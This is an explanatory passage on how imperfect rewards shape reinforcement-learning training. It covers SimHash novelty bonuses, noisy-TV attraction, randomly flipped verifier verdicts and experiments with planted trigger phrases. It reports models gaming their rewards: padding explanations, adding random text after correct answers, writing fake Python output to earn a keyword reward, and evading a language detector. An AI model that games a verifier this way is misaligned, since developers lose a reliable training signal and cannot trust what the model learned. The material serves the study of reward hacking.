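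Other flaws had different effects. A verifier that checked only the decision gave almost every output full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. When the verifier made random errors in reading which features the model had named, the model learned less, and at high error rates it ended up worse than at the start. A verifier that used an outdated set of rules did little harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

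Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality and measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency verifier's selection error was 21% and the recall verifier's was 13%. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. For the same selection error and share of useful training steps, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. A model can learn to produce whatever a verifier overrates, while a verifier that scores too low mainly wastes training signal.

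Runs with other software, models and settings confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. In all ten further runs with the sufficiency verifier, the model ended up less faithful than one trained on the oracle reward, though in three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The loss of faithfulness ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. Under the same conditions, the loss was 0.122 with the recall verifier and 0.083 with the sufficiency verifier.

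The padding persisted when the researchers gave the trained models real access-control policies to explain. The model trained on sufficiency named nearly every feature and tied for the lowest precision, at 0.702, but its recall was 0.965 and its F1 of 0.779 was the highest of all the models. Naming almost everything happened to work well for F1 on these policies, so the padding was visible in the precision score but not in the combined one.

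## Hash codes as a reward for novelty

Some rewards favor whatever has not occurred before, unlike overlap scores, which reward outputs for matching a reference. They help in tasks where a policy earns nothing until it completes a long series of correct actions, because random trial and error seldom gets that far. An agent is a policy that acts in a game or simulation, and a state is what it observes at each step, such as the picture on the screen. A count-based bonus is an extra reward for reaching states that the agent has rarely visited.

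Counting works well when there are few states. But an agent playing a video game rarely sees exactly the same picture twice, so nearly every state would have a count of 1 and earn the same bonus. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) used a hash function to group similar states, then counted visits to each group.

### Counting with SimHash

An ordinary hash function gives similar inputs unrelated values. SimHash, which Moses Charikar introduced in 2002, tends to give similar inputs the same value. A program first describes the state s as a list of numbers, g(s). It then multiplies this list by a matrix A of random numbers with k rows, and keeps only the signs of the results:

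φ(s) = sgn(A g(s)).

Each row of A is a random direction, and each sign shows whether the state's vector points along that direction or against it. The k signs form a k-bit code. If the angle between two vectors is θ degrees, they differ on any given bit with probability θ/180, so they share the whole code with probability (1 − θ/180)^k. Longer codes therefore make finer distinctions. Vectors one degree apart share the whole code with probability 91% at 16 bits, 24% at 256 bits and 6% at 512 bits.

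The program keeps a count n for each code and increases it by one at every visit. The agent then receives the bonus

r⁺(s) = β / √n(φ(s)),

where β sets the size of the bonus. The inverse square root comes from earlier theory on problems with few states. Training maximizes the task's own reward plus the bonus, but evaluation ignores the bonus.

For example, suppose a state consists of an agent's position and the brightness of a flickering lamp, each measured relative to its average. The lamp is irrelevant to the task. The code's three bits record whether the position is positive, whether the brightness is positive, and whether the position is greater than the brightness. With β = 1, five visits might go as follows.

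| Visit | Position | Brightness | Code | Count | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 111 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 111 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 110 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 101 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 111 | 3 | 0.58 |

On the second visit, the agent reaches a new position but receives only part of the bonus, because the state has the same hash code as the state on the first visit. On the third and fourth visits, the agent is back at position 3 but receives the full bonus, because the lamp has changed.

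These two errors affect training differently. When a new state shares a code with an old one, the agent receives too little reward. It has nothing to gain from such collisions, though it may neglect places worth exploring. With a quoting reward, a collision instead gives undeserved credit. When irrelevant detail changes the code, the agent receives too much reward, and training can reinforce whatever produces the detail. In the example, the lamp can produce only three codes at position 3, so the extra reward soon shrinks. With hundreds of bits and a changing picture, the agent may practically never run out of new codes.

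### Control tasks and Atari games

Tang and colleagues first tested the bonus on four simulated control tasks with rare rewards. In one, a running robot earned nothing until it had moved a set distance forward. With 32-bit codes, agents reached the goal in all four tasks. Without the bonus, the same learning algorithm relied on random variation in its actions and failed in all of them. VIME, a more complex method that rewards agents for gaining information about how the environment works, did better on the running task but worse on another.

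They then trained agents on six Atari games for 50 million steps each, using three ways to describe the screen. The first applied SimHash directly to the pixels. The second used hand-made features, which divide the screen into squares and record the approximate average color of each. They capture the positions of objects but ignore tiny movements. The third used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each picture into a short code and reconstruct the picture from it. The table shows average game scores.

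| Game | No bonus | Pixels | Hand-made features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 4,683 | 3,150 | 5,214 |
| Gravitar | 486 | 468 | 604 | 482 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 238 | 75 |
| Solaris | 2,758 | 2,897 | 1,201 | 4,467 |
| Venture | 121 | 263 | 616 | 445 |

Hashing improved most scores, but no single way of describing the screen was best for every game. Hand-made features gave the highest scores on three games but cut the score on Solaris by more than half. Each score is an average of only three to five runs, so the small differences mean little.

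These results were close to the best of their time on several games, but not on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross many rooms and collect keys before scoring much. An earlier method had scored 3,439 there using pseudo-counts, which estimate how often a state has occurred from a model of how likely each picture is. The method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) exceeded average human performance on this game without hashing or counts. Its bonus was the error of a neural network trained to predict the output of another, randomly initialized network.

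### Codes that are too short or too long

Tang and colleagues also varied the code length for SimHash on pixels. They reduced β for longer codes to keep the average bonus roughly constant.

| Game | No bonus | 16 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits | 256 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 3,326 | 4,029 | 3,932 | 4,683 | 1,117 |
| Venture | 121 | 0 | 218 | 142 | 263 | 306 |

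A 16-bit code has only 65,536 possible values, which Tang and colleagues judged too few to separate states that differ in meaningful ways. On Frostbite, 512-bit codes captured trivial details of the picture, so every state looked new and the score fell well below that of an agent with no bonus, but on Venture, 512 bits gave the best score.

The size of the bonus also matters. In another set of Frostbite runs, the agent read the console's memory instead of the screen. With 256-bit codes, the score rose from 397 without a bonus to 7,849 at β = 0.2, then fell to 374 at β = 1.6, where the bonus overwhelmed the game's own reward.

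Accidental collisions in the stored counts mattered much less than which states SimHash grouped together. To save computation, Tang and colleagues kept the counts in six arrays of about a million counters each, a structure similar to a counting Bloom filter. Each code maps to one counter in each array, and the program uses the lowest of the six values. By their formula, a new code would have about a 6% chance of a count above zero after a million different codes had been stored. Arrays 15 times as large gave almost the same average bonus, and an exact table gave similar scores but needed 2.7 times as much computation.

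### Agents drawn to noise

A further experiment by Tang and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge provides the clearest evidence that a reward based on hash codes can favor irrelevant detail. They hand-designed a code from the game's memory that included the room number and the agent's approximate location, and tried adding the positions of enemies in the first two rooms.

The average score fell from 5,661 to 1,672 when the hash codes included enemy positions. The agent watched enemies from a distance, since their movements kept producing new codes, and neglected to explore other rooms. When the researchers replaced the enemy positions with random values, the score rose to 3,112.

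The difference between random and systematic errors may explain this result. If the random values varied in the same way wherever the agent went, they added a similar bonus to every behavior. Enemy movements produced new codes only in certain rooms, so the agent could earn more by staying there. This explanation is an inference that Tang and colleagues did not test.

The best-known example of attraction to noise is the "noisy TV" problem, and the experiments on it did not use hashing. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for errors in predicting what they would observe next. In a maze with nine rooms, agents with this bonus usually learned to reach the goal every time, while agents rewarded only for reaching it never found it. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning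 slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) reports that another agent rewarded for prediction errors learned to fire its weapon constantly, which kept changing the picture.

Newer rewards can still have this problem. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested several, none of which used hash codes, on a task in which a car must escape from a valley. They added an action that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. With one prediction-error reward, the share of possible states that the agent visited fell from 91% to 13%. With the random-network bonus, it fell from 46% to 28%. They proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead of prediction errors, since noise never becomes more predictable. With this reward, the share fell only from 77% to 67%.

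Exact counts don't solve the problem either. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) describes an agent in the game environment MiniHack whose observations included a clock. Every observation was unique and every count was 1, so the method failed completely. The agent could not control the clock, so the bonus did not draw it toward any particular behavior, but the bonus also gave no guidance.

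In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved that a count-based bonus can favor noise even when the counts are exact. They consider a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then leaves the display off. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but it keeps the display showing random digits and colors that follow a known rule, so they teach the agent nothing.

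There are four possible observations, and the bonus is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation that has occurred N times before. After an inspection, almost every observation is the same, so the bonuses over H steps add up to about 2√H. An agent that chooses play and keeps pressing the right button spreads its observations over three values and collects about 3.4√H. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes the total bonus skips the inspection. Better hashing would not help here, because the bonus rewards rare observations whether or not they are informative.

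### Counts in language model training

Language models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on a few ways of answering, so researchers have recently tried novelty bonuses on them too. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) applied the method of Tang and colleagues to mathematical reasoning. They represented each prompt and response by an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the model's last layer, and hashed it with SimHash. The bonus was again inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the hash code had appeared.

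Most responses received the same code or neighboring codes, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which they think cannot capture the differences between long chains of reasoning. This is the first of the two errors, in which new states look old. Longer codes would separate more responses, but if the embeddings do not reflect the reasoning, the added distinctions might only record differences in wording.

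Dai and colleagues published no test scores for the hashed bonus and turned to a different one, which rewards responses to which the model assigns low probability. Because such a bonus could encourage strange, low-quality text, they capped it at a third of the reward for correctness. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 50.6% when they removed the bonus partway through training, but stayed at 48.2% when they kept it at full weight throughout.

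Other projects estimate counts without hash codes. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) considers hashing but uses a "coin-flip" network instead, and *Count Counts* (2025) also uses one. On each visit to a state, the program draws a random label of +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict the average label for that state. After n visits, the expected square of this average is 1/n, so a prediction closer to zero indicates a more familiar state. The network generalizes between similar responses, but its estimates still depend on how the model represents them.

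In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) avoided having to represent whole responses by counting only final answers. Models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so exact counts were practical. A program treated mathematically equivalent answers as the same. The bonus was 1/√N for an answer the model had given N times to that question.

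This bonus helped models solve more of the training questions but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect it encouraged the models to return to answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, for example, an answer earns a positive bonus only if the model has given it fewer than four times. To prevent "bonus hacking", the researchers also excluded the final answer's words from the training update, so the model could not directly learn to write unusual answers.

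Counting new phrases instead of new answers makes the second error more likely, because a model can reword an old solution. *ExTra* (2026) compared a bonus for new 4-grams with one for new embeddings. With the embedding bonus, the model solved 5 percentage points more of the problems when it had 16 attempts at each, and 1 point more when it had a single attempt. *ExTra* attributes this advantage to paraphrases, which contain new 4-grams but follow the same reasoning. Raising the weight of the embedding bonus to five times its default substantially reduced performance.

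Rewards based on embeddings can also encourage noise. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded groups of responses whose embeddings pointed in different directions. When they combined this with a reward that checked only the final answer, the model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. The random text made the responses look diverse, and the answer check did not penalize it. For reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the answer check with a reward model.

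## Experiments with planted trigger phrases

Researchers noticed the caption fragments and the random text after correct answers only once models had learned to write them. A more controlled way to study such failures is to add a known error to a correct verifier and observe how it affects training. Random errors are the natural baseline because a policy cannot learn to cause them.

### How random errors weaken the signal

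Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at a false-positive rate FPR and rejects correct ones at a false-negative rate FNR, whatever the answers contain. A correct answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. Let J = 1 − FPR − FNR. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the average reward is FPR + Jp, and subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

correct answer: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + Jp) = J(1 − p)

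wrong answer: FPR − (FPR + Jp) = −Jp

A correct verifier would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J.

For example, if the verifier has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, J is 0.7. If the policy solves half of its problems, the average reward is 0.55. Correct answers earn 0.9 on average, which is 0.35 above the mean. With an error-free verifier, they would earn 0.5 above the mean.

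GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that this multiplies the signal by a further factor, the standard deviation of the correct rewards divided by that of the noisy ones. The factor is close to 1 in the example, but on a problem that the policy solves in only 10% of attempts, it reduces the signal from 70% to 47% of its normal strength.

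Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled GRPO without a penalty for drifting away from the starting model and tracked how J affects the probability of a wrong answer over a whole training run. If J is positive, that probability falls toward zero. If J is zero, the reward carries no information that could improve the policy. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed but leaves the end point unchanged.

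El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when training includes a drift penalty, random errors do lower the accuracy at which training settles, by an amount that depends heavily on the penalty's weight. For the error rates above and a problem that the starting model solves half of the time, accuracy by their formula settles at 85% instead of nearly 100% if the weight is 1. If the weight is 0.1, the loss is less than one answer in a billion, so a weak penalty would not explain a large loss.

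### Experiments with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Python programming problems. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,410 steps while randomly flipping its unit-test verdicts. The table shows average accuracy on new problems over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
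| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

As predicted, the sign of J determined whether the model improved. The noisy runs still ended below the run with a correct verifier, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether longer training would have closed the gap.

The two runs with a J of 0.3 ended at different accuracies. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress without false negatives, the opposite of what happened. A simpler explanation is that most of the model's answers were wrong at the start. When 87% of answers are wrong, a verifier with a false-positive rate of 70% misjudges 61% of all answers, while one with a false-negative rate of 70% misjudges only 9%. J measures the average signal but not the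 random variation around it.

More computing power may not make up for the errors either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics with random errors and sampling more answers per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted despite much more compute. The test did not vary the length of training, so more steps might still help.

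Some models tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. But a Llama model collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

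El Mansouri and colleagues found a similar contrast between models. With a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 40%, Qwen3-4B reached 24.9% on a mathematics benchmark instead of 52.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs did not clip large updates, as GRPO normally does. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so its absence may explain part of the lost accuracy.

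The effect of verifier errors also depends on how they cluster. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and compared several ways of flipping 10% of the verdicts. The final score was 0.884 with correct verdicts, 0.883 when they flipped all the verdicts for a prompt's group of answers, 0.863 when they flipped the verdicts of individual answers, and 0.852 when they flipped individual test results.

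J is 0.8 in all three cases, but the flipped verdicts affect groups differently. Flipping every verdict in a group exactly reverses its advantages, so nine in ten groups give a perfect signal and one in ten gives the opposite signal. Flipping verdicts on individual answers changes which answers in a group look best, and 57% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong verdict.

For whole-group flips, the average loss stayed below 1 point at error rates of up to 20% and was about 2 points at 30%. Performance dropped sharply once the error rate reached 40%. Plesner and colleagues caution that they had only 90 test problems and that the true loss at 20% could be as high as 2.9 points. They ran each experiment with individual flips only twice. They drew new errors every time a problem came up, so no answer repeatedly benefited from the same mistake.

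Lasting errors in the answer key do more harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated the damage because their supposedly wrong reference answers included correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers in one such set were right. After removing the correct answers, Zhu and Kang found that a model trained on wrong references did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than one trained on correct references. Human errors in a dataset of database queries lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

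A wrong reference answer causes a systematic error, in which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time and rejects every correct one. The false-negative rate is therefore 100% and J cannot be above zero on that prompt. The policy can memorize the accepted answer, but that answer seldom helps on other prompts, whereas a trigger phrase can earn a reward on every prompt.

### Planting errors in a correct verifier

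To measure the effect of triggers, Egashira and colleagues chose a task on which a program could grade every answer correctly. The problems were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, from a collection of computer-generated problems called Reasoning Gym. The researchers could then reward the model with a faulty verifier while tracking its real performance with the program.

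They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. In each of the main runs, they added one kind of error to the correct verifier:

- Random errors: it accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejected 20% or 50% of correct ones.
- Format errors: it rejected correct answers that used the LaTeX code for displaying a formula. In other runs, it rejected those that did not use it.
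- Tolerance: it accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the correct value.
- Keywords: it accepted any answer containing "Certainly" or, in other runs, "python".

After training, each model made 16 attempts at each of 500 new problems. The table shows the share that were correct.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct verifier | 85.6% | 93.5% |
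| Random, accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
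| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues measured the starting accuracies with the same sampling randomness they used in training. With less randomness, Qwen already solved 53.3% of the problems before training, and OLMo solved 28.3%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

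### Delay, plateau and collapse

According to Egashira and colleagues, random errors and systematic false negatives make the model learn more slowly, but it still reaches a similar accuracy. The Qwen results fit this well, since none of those runs ended more than 3.4 points below the run with a correct verifier. But OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, and only a longer run could show whether that gap was temporary.

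For OLMo, random false negatives did more harm than random false positives at the 50% rate, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found. The model's accuracy may explain the difference. Once 90% of answers are correct, rejecting half of the correct ones misjudges 45% of all answers, while accepting half of the wrong ones misjudges only 5%.

A policy can escape a systematic false negative by avoiding whatever causes it. When the verifier rejected answers with the formula code, the models stopped using the code, and after that their rewards were accurate. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that misled the language-detection program. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

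Systematic false positives had a different effect. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. All four answers to a problem then usually received the same reward, so their advantages were zero and the model stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The trigger phrase "Certainly" also led to a plateau. Accuracy leveled off well above its starting point, but 21 points below the normal result for Qwen and 39 points below it for OLMo.

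Rewarding "python" made both models collapse. The share of problems Qwen solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 86.2% before training to 4.0% afterwards, so it had largely lost the ability to find the right answers. After training on "Certainly", Qwen solved 90.0% within 16 attempts, close to the 91.0% it solved after normal training, but it gave the right answers less reliably.

Random errors cannot explain this collapse. The "python" verifier had no false negatives, so J could not fall below zero. If its errors had been random, the worst outcome would have been no improvement in accuracy. Training reduced accuracy because the false positives favored a particular way of answering.

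### Why the two keywords had different effects

The rewarded word changed how the models answered. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like Python code and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. For the sum above, one such answer gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with a measure called conditional advantage. For a trigger t,

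C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over all outputs y in S_t,

where S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger and A*(y) is the advantage that a correct verifier would give output y. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group and negative if they tend to be worse.

For example, suppose two of four answers are correct. A verifier that judges all four correctly gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is then +1 if only the two correct answers contain it, 0 if one correct and one wrong answer contain it, and −1 if only the two wrong answers contain it.

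Egashira and colleagues then tested whether conditional advantage predicts the outcome, using trigrams (runs of three tokens) as triggers. They sampled 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for trigrams that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. After excluding those with symbols or numbers, they had 148 trigrams, 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 119 with a negative one. They trained a separate model for each of the 29 positive trigrams and for each of 22 negative ones.

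The outcome depended on both conditional advantage and starting frequency. The table shows four of the triggers, with the average reward a correct verifier would have given at the end.

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
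| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. The trigger "Add the first" appears naturally in worked solutions, so training on correct answers also made it more common. As more answers contained the phrase, the reward became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Among triggers with a negative conditional advantage, the damage depended on how common the phrase was. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but the more common one destroyed the model's performance, while the rarer one had almost no effect. Egashira and colleagues explain that correct answers seldom contain such a phrase, so rewarding correct answers makes a rare trigger even rarer. When the trigger is common, answers containing it receive enough undeserved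 rewards early on for the phrase to spread.

The model trained on "reason step by" learned to produce this trigger by repeating its instructions, which contained the phrase "Please reason step by step". The repetition left no room for the task, so the model never reached an answer.

Egashira and colleagues trained each of these models only once. They planned 300 steps per run but also set a four-hour limit, partly because collapsing models wrote very long answers. Of the 51 runs, 18 stopped early. The experiment therefore shows a broad pattern but not the exact threshold at which a trigger becomes dangerous.

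The experiment did not use a Bloom filter, but the role of starting frequency suggests that a policy is more likely to exploit boilerplate n-grams than a particular hash false positive, which it would rarely produce at first.

### Triggers that are unreliable or hard to produce

A trigger does less harm if it works only some of the time. When "python" earned an undeserved reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not end in complete collapse. The Qwen model began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps and reached mediocre accuracy. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training went almost normally. A wrong answer containing "python" then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1, so solving the problem was the better strategy.

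Egashira and colleagues also rewarded wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. Most of these runs showed only a delay, and the false-positive rate stayed below 30%, probably because the models could not easily control answer length. Ranges did more damage when they were wider or near 300 tokens, the length that answers tended to reach in normal training.

### A narrower tolerance that did more harm

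In the tolerance experiments, the verifier accepted wrong answers on both sides of the correct value. Egashira and colleagues then cut this range in half, so that the only wrong answers the verifier accepted were slightly too high in some runs and slightly too low in others. The symmetric verifier would also have accepted all of these answers, so the one-sided verifier had a lower false-positive rate at the start.

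Yet the one-sided verifiers led to worse results, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance could cause a collapse, while the symmetric tolerance had caused only a plateau. In both cases, the false-positive rate eventually rose to nearly 100%.

Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the correct value is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. A model that makes small mistakes is safest aiming for 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the model is safer aiming for 105, because a small mistake in either direction will still pass. The narrower range therefore rewards aiming for the wrong value, and its lower initial error rate does not show this.

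### Mixing in a correct verifier

A correct verifier often takes too many resources to use at every step, so Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use is enough by alternating between it and the faulty verifier during training. With the tolerance and "Certainly" errors, using the correct verifier once every 10 steps was mostly enough that the errors delayed improvement instead of causing a plateau.

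With "python" as the trigger phrase, using the correct verifier on one step in 10 only slowed the collapse slightly. Using it every second step prevented the collapse, but the correct verifier was then doing half of the grading, which removes much of the benefit of a verifier that takes fewer resources.

Even when accuracy recovered, the models in most cases kept using the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate rose to 100%. The models had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the training steps that used it provided no signal, and the models learned only from the steps that used the correct verifier. A developer who went back to the faulty verifier alone would have no signal to improve or correct the model.

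### How far the results extend

The main experiments showed the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses when repeated with three random seeds, though the accuracies varied somewhat. Two other training algorithms gave similar results, as did a shorter run with the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3.

Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The same planted error had no effect on this model because it never wrote "python" during training. But the model collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers and making them exact earned little extra reward.

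The models were small, except in the 32-billion-parameter run, and every experiment used the same arithmetic task with hand-designed verifier errors. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that a real verifier may have several faults that interact and depend on the prompt as well as the answer. They tested one such combination, a verifier that accepted "Certainly" but rejected answers in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error had caused a collapse on its own.

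## Wrong answers accepted on many prompts

The keyword "python" earned a reward on every prompt, whereas a mistake in an answer key affects only one. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that this difference may explain why some studies find that training amplifies a verifier's false positives, while others find that the trained model only inherits errors the starting model already made. Li and colleagues varied the number of prompts on which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer while keeping its false-positive rate fixed.

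### What training would do at its optimum

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty maximizes

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's outputs y, and it is zero when the two models are identical. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

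π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. The ratio between two accepted answers therefore stays the same, even if one is correct and the other is a false positive.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the verifier accepts the correct one and one of the two wrong ones.

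| Answer | Verdict | Starting model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | accept | 30% | 62% | 74% | 75% |
| B, wrong | accept | 10% | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| C, wrong | reject | 60% | 17% | 1% | 0% |

Training makes A and B more common by the same factor, so B always makes up a quarter of the accepted answers. These false positives limit the policy's accuracy to 75%, however weak the penalty. The last column matches the result of resampling from the starting model until the verifier accepts an answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the accepted share after training as a / (a + (1 − a)e^(−1/β)), where a is the share accepted before training. Here a is 40%, so the accepted share is 83% at β = 0.5.

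The result holds for each prompt separately. If a developer pools the accepted outputs from all prompts, the share of false positives can rise even though training has only filtered the answers. Suppose the starting model solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and never gives an accepted wrong answer to it. On a hard prompt, it gives the correct answer 5% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time. False positives make up 5% of all accepted outputs at first. Once the verifier accepts nearly every output on both prompts, that share rises to about 25%, because the hard prompt now supplies about half of the accepted outputs. Li and colleagues calculate that filtering alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their experiment, so they average the share over prompts instead.

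Real training may not reach this optimum. Dymetman argues that a model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution but can easily learn to repeat a few accepted outputs. In one example, the outputs are sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and the verifier accepts the nine sequences whose first and last symbols match. The policy's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it cannot match the first symbol directly. The policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol at β = 0.2, and 97% on just one of them at β = 0.1. All nine accepted sequences were equally valid, but with a faulty verifier the surviving output could presumably be a false positive.

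Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, avoid some of this concentration by training directly toward the filtered distribution. They aim to keep a variety of correct answers, but the same target would also preserve the starting model's mix of correct answers and false positives.

### How one prompt affects another

Training also differs from the filter result because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a policy sometimes answers "23" to several multiplication problems. On a problem where the verifier accepts "23", the answer earns more than the policy's average reward, so training makes it more likely, while on a problem where the verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely. Because the parameters are shared, either change usually carries over to the other problems, so the probability of "23" on one problem also depends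 on whether the verifier accepts it on the others.

If the policy's pass rate is V on every prompt, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one −V, before any division by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers "23" equally often on ten problems, and the verifier accepts it on four of them. At a pass rate of 30%, the advantages add up to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 on the four problems and 6 × (−0.3) = −1.8 on the other six, so the answer becomes more common. At 60%, the totals are 1.6 and −3.6, so it becomes rarer. Training can therefore amplify a wrong answer early on and suppress it later as the pass rate rises.

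Li and colleagues express this as a condition. Shared training pushes a wrong answer h up when

u_eff > V, with u_eff = (sum of w over prompts that accept h) / (sum of w over all prompts).

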